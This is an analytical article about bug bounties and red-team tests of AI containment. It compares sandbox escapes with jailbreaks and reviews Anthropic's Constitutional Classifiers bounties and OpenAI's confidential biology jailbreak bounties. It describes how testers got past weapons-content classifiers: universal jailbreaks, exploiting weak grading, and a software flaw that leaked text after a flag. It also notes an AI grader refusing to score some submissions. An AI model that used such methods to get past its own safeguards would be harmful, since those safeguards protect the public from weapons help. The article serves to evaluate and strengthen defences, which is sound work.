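# Bug bounties and limited-scope security probes as tests of AI containment

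## What bug bounties and limited-scope probes test

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report under published rules. Large software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, report that Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. AI developers have since adopted bounties too. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, lists programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also hire security teams, hold contests and let government institutes test their models. Much of this testing concerns containment, which means keeping an AI system's actions and dangerous outputs within limits its operator sets.

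Nearly every bug bounty or other test of AI containment is a limited-scope probe, which means the organiser restricts it in advance to named targets, methods, time or goals. Company announcements that no one broke a system, and news reports that a researcher escaped an AI sandbox, usually leave out these limits. To judge how much safer or more dangerous the result makes the system look, readers need to know what the testers were allowed to attack and what counted as a break. They also need to know who the testers were, how much time, money and inside knowledge they had, and whether the organiser would have published a different result.

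### Two meanings of containment

Suppose someone uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and asks for a chart. The model writes a short program, which runs on the company's servers. The company cannot know in advance what the program will do, so it uses a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop the code inside from reaching other systems, such as another customer's files or the company's internal network. An escape happens when code gets out of the sandbox.

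Now suppose the same person asks the chatbot how to make a poison gas at home and it refuses. No code has run, but a safeguard has blocked the answer. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. For example, developers train models to refuse and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a safeguard. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on every question in a set test, or on nearly all harmful questions.

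Results about jailbreaks do not carry over to sandbox escapes, or vice versa. A jailbreak gives the user forbidden text, but no program leaves its sandbox. An escape often needs no jailbreak, because on many products a customer can write a hostile program and have the service run it. If a company's classifiers withstand months of attacks, that is not evidence that its sandbox is secure.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat jailbreaks separately from technical security flaws. Anthropic's bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code excludes jailbreaks. The company accepts universal jailbreaks through a separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI assigns entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to technical security flaws but not to jailbreaks.

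A screenshot of a chatbot running system commands is not evidence of a sandbox escape, because running code inside the sandbox is an ordinary feature of the product. A July 2024 copy of OpenAI's rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd listed code execution inside the sandbox as out of scope, along with jailbreaks. In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, published in November 2024, the software developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's reason, which was that the product is meant to run code. He also quoted its requirement that anyone who claims to have got outside the sandbox attach the output of a command that identifies the machine.

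### How a bounty runs

The organiser starts by writing the scope. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) examines more than 480,000 reports that researchers sent through Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. It describes a scope as the websites, applications or devices open to testing, the kinds of flaw that earn a reward, and the methods researchers may use. The rules often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith researchers who follow the rules.

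Then the organiser decides who may take part. A public programme admits anyone on the platform, and a private one admits only researchers the organiser invites. Private programmes are the norm, making up 92 per cent of the programmes in the Bugcrowd data that never switched between the two types.

A researcher who finds a flaw sends in a report, normally with steps to repeat the attack and often with a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker can exploit the flaw. Attacks on language models are harder to repeat because the same input may work on one try and fail on the next. To address this, OpenAI (2026) set a threshold in the Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March. A report of planted text that hijacks someone else's AI agent counts only if the hijack works at least half the time.

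Staff at the company or the platform then triage the reports as rejected, duplicate (a valid flaw that somebody else had already reported) or unique. They reject reports that nobody could reproduce and reports on things outside the scope, so a rejected report may describe a real flaw. A finding is a flaw that the organiser confirms as valid and in scope. Wang and colleagues say that most reports at Google lead to no bug, and that in 2025 a surge of poor reports written with AI tools increased reviewers' workload, sometimes to a critical degree.

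Programmes usually pay per root cause. The first person to report a distinct flaw gets the money and later reporters typically get nothing, which helps explain why only 18.5 per cent of reports to the paying programmes on Bugcrowd earned a payment. Google's reviewers merge bugs that they trace to the same cause. They can also split one report into several bugs when several product teams have to make repairs. The numbers of reports, bugs and payments can therefore differ widely for the same programme, and news stories may report any of the three.

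The last steps are the fix and the disclosure. Once the responsible team has repaired the flaw, the test result describes an older version of the system. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the affected party first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. However, the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms from automated systems, found that target organisations typically hold a right of non-disclosure.

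### Hired teams, contests and institutes

In a penetration test, the client contracts a security team and pays for its time whether or not it finds anything. If the test produces a null result, meaning no finding of the kind sought, the client at least knows that somebody spent time looking. Nobody is obliged to work on a bug bounty, so a null result there may mean that hardly anyone looked.

Before the work starts, the client and the testing team agree on the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards institute, defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. In NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) write that testing is often narrow in scope because time is limited, and that organisations tend to avoid techniques that could disrupt their systems. Attackers take as long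 as they need and use whatever works. In a covert test, where the client's IT staff do not know about the exercise, the team normally gets in through the most basic weaknesses it can find and may stop once it reaches an agreed level of access. The report may therefore describe only one way in, even if there are others.

A bounty run as a contest has a closing date and a prize pool. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) identifies five bounty programmes for bias in AI systems, all run as contests. Twitter's 2021 contest gave participants one week and the code of its image-cropping tool. Four judges scored the entries, and five winners shared $7,000, so a sixth sound entry would have earned nothing. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users, and the Algorithmic Justice League's researchers objected that this discouraged people from looking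 for harms to small groups.

A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute usually works by agreement with the developer and often sees a model before release. Its staff can run the same tasks many times and report a success rate, which a bounty cannot provide because nobody records the failed attempts. Institutes also run cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, often with the model's safeguards off. A high score is evidence about the model's ability, but customers may be using the model with safeguards that the test did not cover.

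### Design choices and the bias they bring

The Algorithmic Justice League's report on bounties, by Josh Kenway and colleagues, describes a set of "design levers", which Kucenko and colleagues reproduce. The levers are the organiser's choices about whose systems to include, how to pay, who may take part, who manages the programme, how long it runs, what researchers may publish, and how much scope and access they get. Kenway and colleagues meant the levers as a guide for organisers, but readers can also use them to judge which way a result is probably biased.

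Scope matters most in interpreting these tests. A narrow scope usually makes a system look safer than it is, because flaws outside it don't count. OpenAI's private biology bounty, for example, pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat one preset biosafety challenge, so a hole in the company's sandbox would not affect the result. A loose scope makes a system look less safe than it is. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language, and if it paid for them, the count of "breaks" would rise without any increase in danger. Success thresholds can also exclude attacks that are still dangerous. A hijack that works one time in three fails OpenAI's 50 per cent rule, yet an attacker with five independent tries would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

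Testers' access ranges from "closed box", where they have only what the public has, to "open box", where they get documents, source code or other help. Closed-box testers spend part of their time learning what a patient attacker would learn anyway, so the system tends to look stronger than it is. Open-box testers may find flaws that few outsiders could reach. NIST's manual advises teams that test from both outside and inside to do the outside test first, because inside knowledge would make it less valid. Results from early access can apply to a version that customers do not have, as they did when Anthropic invited researchers to attack a safety system it had not yet deployed.

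The evidence on rewards is unusually good. In July 2024 Google raised its top payment from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the six months from the change with the eighteen months before it. The number of bugs found in the highest-impact tier rose by three a month, and reports of exceptional merit rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month. The number of newcomers per month stayed roughly level. The extra serious bugs came from veterans who turned to harder targets and from a small group of very productive new arrivals. Wang and colleagues warn that outside events may account for some of this, though two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant rise. Since a bigger reward cannot have put new flaws into Google's products, at least some of the serious bugs were probably there already, and the people able to find them were doing better-paid work.

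Duration can also mislead. A one-week contest doesn't test a system against an attacker who needs a month. In a programme that runs for years, reports become less frequent, either because the easy flaws have been found or because researchers have left. Zrahia and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because 86 private programmes in their data later opened to the public. By their estimate, programmes that opened received about 23 more reports a week and about six more unique flaws than those that stayed private, although the increase faded quickly. So there were still flaws to find while reports to those programmes were declining.

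Headcounts are a poor guide to who took part. Of the 31,754 people who had sent reports through Bugcrowd, the top 100 sent nearly 23 per cent of all reports and earned 44 per cent of the money. The odds that a report was a unique finding were 1.8 times as high in private programmes as in public ones. A public challenge with thousands of sign-ups may have attracted very few people with the skill to break the system, in which case a null result is more reassuring than it should be. Invited specialists may break a system that few real attackers could, which can make it seem less secure against those attackers than it is. Which error matters depends on the threat model, which specifies the attackers a defence is meant to stop and their skills and access.

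Disclosure rules determine which findings can become public. When researchers may not publish, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme found nothing or kept its findings private. The Algorithmic Justice League adds that bounty platforms, whose business models and funding tie them to the target organisations, tend to favour those organisations when deciding what to release. Even when researchers are free to publish, the public record is skewed towards successful attacks because they seldom write up failed ones.

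### One system under two scopes

Larkspur, an invented company, has an assistant that runs customers' code in a sandbox. The sandbox's one serious flaw is that code in one customer's sandbox can read another customer's files through a storage service that a supplier operates.

In March, Larkspur holds a two-week public contest. Participants get an ordinary account, and only running code on the machine underneath the sandbox counts. The storage service is out of scope because its supplier has not agreed to testing. Four hundred people sign up. Two of them report the storage flaw, but the triage staff reject both reports, and the headline is "400 hackers fail to escape AI sandbox".

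In April, with the supplier's consent, Larkspur hires three specialists, gives them the source code and puts every route to another customer's data in scope. On the third day they read a file from a second account, which Larkspur had set up for the test. This time the headline is "Researchers break out of AI sandbox in three days". Larkspur had not changed any code between the two tests. Readers in March could not have known that two people had already found the way through. In April, nobody told readers that the specialists had worked from the source code and had read no real customer's file.

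## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties, 2024 to 2026

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample prompts and answers, and Anthropic adds variety by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains two classifiers on the samples. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a set threshold.

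A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, such as students' questions about chemistry homework. Any claim about how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks should therefore include the rate of wrongful refusals.

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of the system since 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its website, describes the first two tests, and a paper of the same name by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) covers the first in more detail. Anthropic's own staff produced nearly all the published figures.

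### The invited bounty of late 2024

Anthropic called for applicants in August 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which mentioned both cybersecurity and weapons, but the test that followed covered only weapons. About 800 people applied through the bounty platform HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

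The participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique to get answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran behind a prototype of the classifiers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. To define "detailed", Anthropic put the same questions to a version of Claude without safety training and drew up a checklist of the key facts in its answers. An automated grader scored each participant's answers against the checklist, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from that version. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

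The top reward was $15,000, and rewards rose with the number of questions answered. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the figure of 3,000 is cautious. They warn, however, that people may overstate their own hours.

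The null result leaves out many partial successes. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for jailbreak reports. Participants sent in 113 reports, nine of which contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. A passing answer needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. When Sharma and colleagues required similar detail instead, no report had more than five passing answers. In later bounties, Anthropic has counted any attack that answers at least six of eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". Some of the nine reports might have qualified under a similar rule, which would have made the 2024 headline less reassuring.

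However, Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring reports and found many that would not have helped anyone carry out the task. Participants had often reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or drawn out a very long answer that happened to contain many of the facts on the checklist. The researchers concluded that participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

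Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success is of limited use to an attacker. They illustrate this with a simple mathematical model in which making a weapon takes a series of steps that must all succeed. A step succeeds 95 per cent of the time with a fully detailed answer from Claude, and 50 per cent of the time with half the detail. The best participant's reports together got full detail on six of the ten questions, so the model assumes a 60 per cent chance of full detail at each step and a 40 per cent chance of half. Each step then has a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 chance of success. Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 8 per cent with an unguarded AI model to about two in a million, a reduction they put at roughly five orders of magnitude.

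The result depends heavily on the number of steps. With five steps, the same assumptions give a 77 per cent chance without the classifiers and 27 per cent with them, which is not much protection. The model also treats the steps as independent, whereas a real attacker could notice a bad answer and ask again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and call the model illustrative.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to an error in the software around the classifiers. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a success because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifier, but as a test of the whole system, the bounty still found a serious flaw, since an attacker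 would not care which component had failed.

The biggest caveat is that the prototype refused too many harmless requests. It refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, where nearly all traffic is harmless. Sharma and colleagues call this refusal rate impractical. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could withstand two months of attacks by skilled people, but Anthropic still had to show that a filter with a practical refusal rate could do the same.

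### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic opened a second test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants again attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time in a demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. In its post about the demo, Anthropic does not name the version of the classifiers used. It was probably the updated system introduced in the same post, which refused far fewer harmless requests and, like the demo, covered only chemical weapons.

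For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants or teams did. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, since the attacker had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last level and change the jailbreak substantially for some other levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a marketing piece that agrees with Anthropic on the main figures, the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks.

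Anthropic had not planned to pay anyone, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for the other two winners, bringing the total to $55,000.

Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count may leave out people who tried the first level and failed, because a chart in the same post gives 339 as the number who passed it.

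The grading also had problems. Anthropic used Claude to compare each answer with one from an unguarded model, and Claude refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, rising to 10 per cent on the fourth question. Most participants ran the grader again. Anthropic later regraded the work of two participants who had passed level seven but not level eight, and found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of all submissions. Errors this rare probably did not change the overall findings, but they can matter when a contest's result depends on one or two winners.

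### Why the outcomes differed

Anthropic changed many things between the two tests.

| | Bounty, late 2024 | Demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably the updated version, which added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
| Target | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
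| Crowd | 183 active participants, by invitation | 339 participants, open to the public |
| Duration | Two months, over 3,000 hours | One week, about 3,700 hours |
| Success rule | One jailbreak for all ten questions | Pass all eight levels, with universality judged afterwards |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission | Automated grading during the attack |
| Top reward | $15,000, with smaller sums for partial success | $20,000, for the first universal jailbreak |

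The looser filter is the most obvious explanation for the break. If Anthropic adjusted the classifiers to let through nearly all of the harmless requests that the prototype had refused, some attacks probably got through too. But Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the queries from the 2024 bounty against improved classifiers that refused only about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. However, the participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who could probe the new version directly might have found weaknesses that the old attacks missed.

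Faster feedback could also explain much of the difference. In the 2024 bounty, participants had to write a report and wait for a verdict. In the demo, they could adjust an attack, have it graded and try again. Anthropic says this made the demo easier than a real attack, because a criminal can only check a recipe for a chemical weapon by trying to follow it. The demo's narrower target may also have helped, since a jailbreak had to work for eight questions on one subject instead of ten across several.

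The success rule explains why there were four winners better than it explains why the system was broken at all. Two of the four used separate jailbreaks and would not have counted as winners under the 2024 rule. The team with the universal jailbreak might well have counted, although the questions and the grader were different.

Differences in effort do not explain much, because total hours were similar and the 2024 participants worked longer on average, about 26 hours each, compared with 11 in the demo. Open entry may have brought in a few unusually able people who had not applied in 2024, but the published figures do not show whether it did. Anthropic changed the system, the questions, the participants and the grading at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

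If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it would have announced that no one had beaten the classifiers, yet four participants did so by the end of the week. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo. Against real attackers on a live service, it could watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, investigate them and update the system.

### What the automated test measured

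Anthropic also tested the updated classifiers without human attackers. It generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts from known techniques and from methods aimed at classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

The bounties could not have produced these figures, because nobody in them attacked an unguarded Claude for comparison. The automated test measured how much protection the classifiers added by sending the same prompts to the model with and without them. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased the computing power required by 23.7 per cent.

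Chemists face a much higher refusal rate than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4 per cent of users' harmless questions about chemistry, and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions.

An important weakness of testing with a fixed list of prompts is that the prompts don't change after a refusal, whereas a human attacker studies the refusal and tries a different approach. Sharma and colleagues noted that no single technique in the automated test obtained answers to all ten questions, and they took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. But within days of the demo's opening, a team had found a universal jailbreak against what was probably the same kind of system. The 4.4 per cent figure is a good measure of how the classifiers handle known attacks, but it gives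 little indication of how long they would hold out against somebody determined to find a new one.

### The programme from May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic launched another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

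By then the bounty had become part of Anthropic's case for releasing its models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company can deploy a model with dangerous knowledge about weapons only with adequate protections, a set it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 safeguards lists the bounty alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls. Anthropic therefore has an interest in seeing few bounty submissions succeed, and it also judges them.

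The announcement of the May bounty gives no results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports some figures, probably from that bounty, on attacks against the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, and four of the jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The testers reported spending an average of about 27 hours finding each of those four.

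In its summary of the same research for general readers, Anthropic says people found one universal jailbreak in its earlier bounty programme. That matches the February demo but leaves out the four found against the later version. Someone who read only the summary would think the first generation of classifiers held up better than it did.

The programme continues on HackerOne. Under its March 2026 rules, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest protected model and can report at any time, without the fixed end date that limited the demo. Anthropic has discretion over which reports to reward. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed.

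### Tests of the successor classifiers

The original classifiers checked prompts and answers separately, so attackers learned to disguise answers to look harmless on their own. Anthropic first responded with the exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its prompt. It resisted attacks better but used 50 per cent more compute. A two-stage version reduced the compute by having a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, a probe that uses very little compute does the screening by reading Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes.

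Testers tried to get all of these systems to answer eight questions on weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Jailbreaks in the bounty that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
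| Original design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade version of the filter. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. This result is much more useful than the one from 2024, because a company could leave this filter switched on. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to the computing required.

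The trend in the table is encouraging, but its last steps rest on very few vulnerabilities. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the production-grade version. If that version had been exactly as weak as the two-stage version, they would have found about 1.7 on average. A later section discusses how much confidence such small counts can support.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the two-stage and production-grade versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find or more rewarding to look for, which strengthens the null results. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities includes attacks that got answers to only six or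 seven, so it may have fallen partly because testers had less reason to report them.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system with the same cost savings and refusal rate as the two-stage version, and it claims that no attack in over 560,000 queries answered all eight questions in comparable detail. That claim covers only the attacks in Anthropic's own testing, so it does not rule out universal jailbreaks like those the expert testers found.

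Counting successful jailbreaks may overstate what attackers gain, since disguising a request often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and to 32 per cent under the other. They find the difference between the attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that do less damage to the answers.

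### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology. When the classifiers detect a sensitive request, a less capable model answers instead. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had also found none in thousands of hours of work before the launch.

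Disputes about what counts as a jailbreak soon followed. A researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic rejected the claim after looking at the examples. According to SecurityWeek, the company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that the classifiers are separate from the model, so bypassing the model's own refusals does not disable them. The distinction is sound, but Anthropic was again judging an attack on its own product.

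An export-control directive led to the model's shutdown within days of its launch. After the controls were lifted, Anthropic said the episode had shown that there was no consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four measures: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, across how many tasks, how easily someone could use it to cause harm, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would include the nine partial successes of 2024 in the result but distinguish them from a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It had mentioned this subject in its 2024 call for applicants but left it out of the test.

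## OpenAI's biology bounties and their confidential results

OpenAI has run bounties for universal biology jailbreaks since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and called the classification precautionary. It then classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

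OpenAI has published the rules of its biology bounties, but its announcements include no results. Anthropic, by contrast, published counts of the jailbreaks its testers found.

### The four programmes

OpenAI published the rules for the first three bounties in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the third into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

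| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Continuing programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications opened | 17 July 2025 | 25 August 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | Until 27 July 2026 | No end date |
| Target | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6, with later models to follow |
| Questions | Ten, biology and chemistry | Ten, biology and chemistry | Five, biology | Number not announced |
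| Must avoid triggering moderation | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Prize for one universal prompt | $25,000, first only | $25,000, first only | $25,000, first only; raised to $50,000 in July | $50,000 |
| Prize for several prompts | $10,000, first team only | $10,000, first team only | No fixed prize | No fixed prize |

In all four, OpenAI may also pay smaller sums for partial success, at its own discretion.

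### What the rules count

The first three bounties asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer every question, starting from a new chat. Such a prompt would be especially dangerous because one skilled person could find it and any novice could paste it in. But the rule appears to leave out attacks in which each message builds on the model's earlier answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for those attacks, in which simulated attackers probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation.

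The single-prompt rule also only partly fits OpenAI's threat model. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects people seeking biological weapons to probe its models persistently. It worries less about any single bad answer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. A universal prompt would be very useful to that attacker, but so would a dozen prompts that each work for one step.

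The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties required the prompt to work "without prompting moderation", but the announcements do not define that phrase. On GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitors can stop an answer while the model is writing it, and OpenAI can also review or ban the account later. Stopping the answer is a real defence, but if the attacker has already read it, a later flag may only lead to them losing the account. A rule that disqualifies attempts flagged later as well as those stopped midway would count some successful attacks as failures.

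The GPT-5.5 bounty covered only Codex Desktop, the desktop application for OpenAI's coding agent. A prompt that worked in ChatGPT but not in Codex Desktop was out of scope, even if both ran GPT-5.5. The choice of product can matter because OpenAI's enforcement thresholds and practices vary between products, according to its GPT-5.6 card.

OpenAI also chooses the participants, by inviting trusted biology red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) and reviewing applications from others, who must give their name, affiliation and experience. This keeps the questions away from strangers, but it excludes capable jailbreakers who want to stay anonymous or publish their work. The announcements do not include the number of people accepted.

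They also don't explain how many tries each question gets, which could matter more than the number of questions. Suppose a prompt gets an answer to each question 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With one try per question, it would get answers to all of them about 11 per cent of the time if there were ten questions (0.8¹⁰) and about 33 per cent of the time if there were five (0.8⁵). A second independent try at each question would raise those chances to about 66 and 82 per cent. Someone comparing the 2025 and 2026 bounties would need to know the retry rule as well as the difficulty of the questions.

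Three imaginary attacks show how much depends on the rules:

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompts that together answer every question | $10,000, if first | $10,000, if first | Partial award at OpenAI's discretion |
| One prompt that answers every question but triggers moderation | $25,000, if first, under the published rule | Partial award at OpenAI's discretion | Partial award at OpenAI's discretion |
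| One prompt that works only in another product | Out of scope | Unclear, because the rules name a model and no product | Out of scope |

Needing three jailbreak prompts instead of one barely hinders an attacker, since saving three pieces of text takes no more skill than saving one. In 2025 OpenAI offered a set prize for participants who needed several prompts. Under the 2026 rules, it could truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak even if a participant had got answers to all five questions using several prompts.

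### What the non-disclosure agreement covers

Participants in all four programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the first three, OpenAI specified that it covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers. On a plain reading, a participant who beats the test cannot publish the prompt or the model's answers, announce that the attack worked, or quote OpenAI's reply. Participants who fail may also be barred from reporting it.

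The agreement restricts the participants. Nothing in the announcements prevents OpenAI from publishing totals, but OpenAI doesn't promise in them to do so. OpenAI called the GPT-5.5 bounty "public" in that model's system card, but only the invitation to apply was public.

Even the programme's scope has become harder to follow. In July 2026, OpenAI promised to tell "our researchers" about future changes, so outsiders may not learn whether the programme now includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

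### The search for a published outcome

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with a major model. Three of the relevant cards came out too early to include results from the bounties on their models. The ChatGPT agent card appeared twelve days before testing began. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and testing started in mid-September. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card at that model's launch, and its entry on the bounty gives no results. The entry gives only the purpose, which was to find out whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed after deployment so that OpenAI could fix it quickly.

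The next two cards came out late enough that they could have reported on earlier bounties. The GPT-5.6 card's account of jailbreak testing covers automated attacks, hired red teams and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not the biology bounties. OpenAI published the Astra card more than five weeks after the GPT-5.5 test closed, and its safeguards section does not mention the bounties either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra refers to external jailbreak testing only in general terms.

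OpenAI's posts about its bounties are no more informative. In March 2026, OpenAI mentioned the private campaigns on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without giving results, and its July announcement included no results from the earlier rounds. In late October 2026, three months after the GPT-5.5 test ended, the page where OpenAI (2026) had advertised it still showed the July text.

None of these accounts gives the number of people who took part in a biology bounty, how long they worked, or the most questions anyone got answered. Nor do they include whether OpenAI paid a prize or fixed a flaw as a result. OpenAI may have published results somewhere less prominent, but the programme's page does not link to any.

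### Why silence fits both outcomes

Participants in the GPT-5 bounty are not allowed to discuss it, and OpenAI has not published the results. The public record could therefore be the same whether nobody got answers to more than two questions or someone cleared all ten in the first week, collected $25,000 and helped OpenAI fix the vulnerability.

Later changes to the rules don't show how earlier participants did. OpenAI may have cut the questions from ten to five because ten was too hard, or because participants had beaten some of the old ones. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, or because a winner had convinced it that the work was worth more.

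OpenAI's silence is evidence only if the company is more likely to announce one outcome than the other. Suppose it would announce a null result 30 per cent of the time and a successful jailbreak 10 per cent of the time. A reader who started at even odds and saw no announcement should then put the chance of a successful jailbreak at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show that even a threefold preference for announcing good news can leave the estimate almost unchanged.

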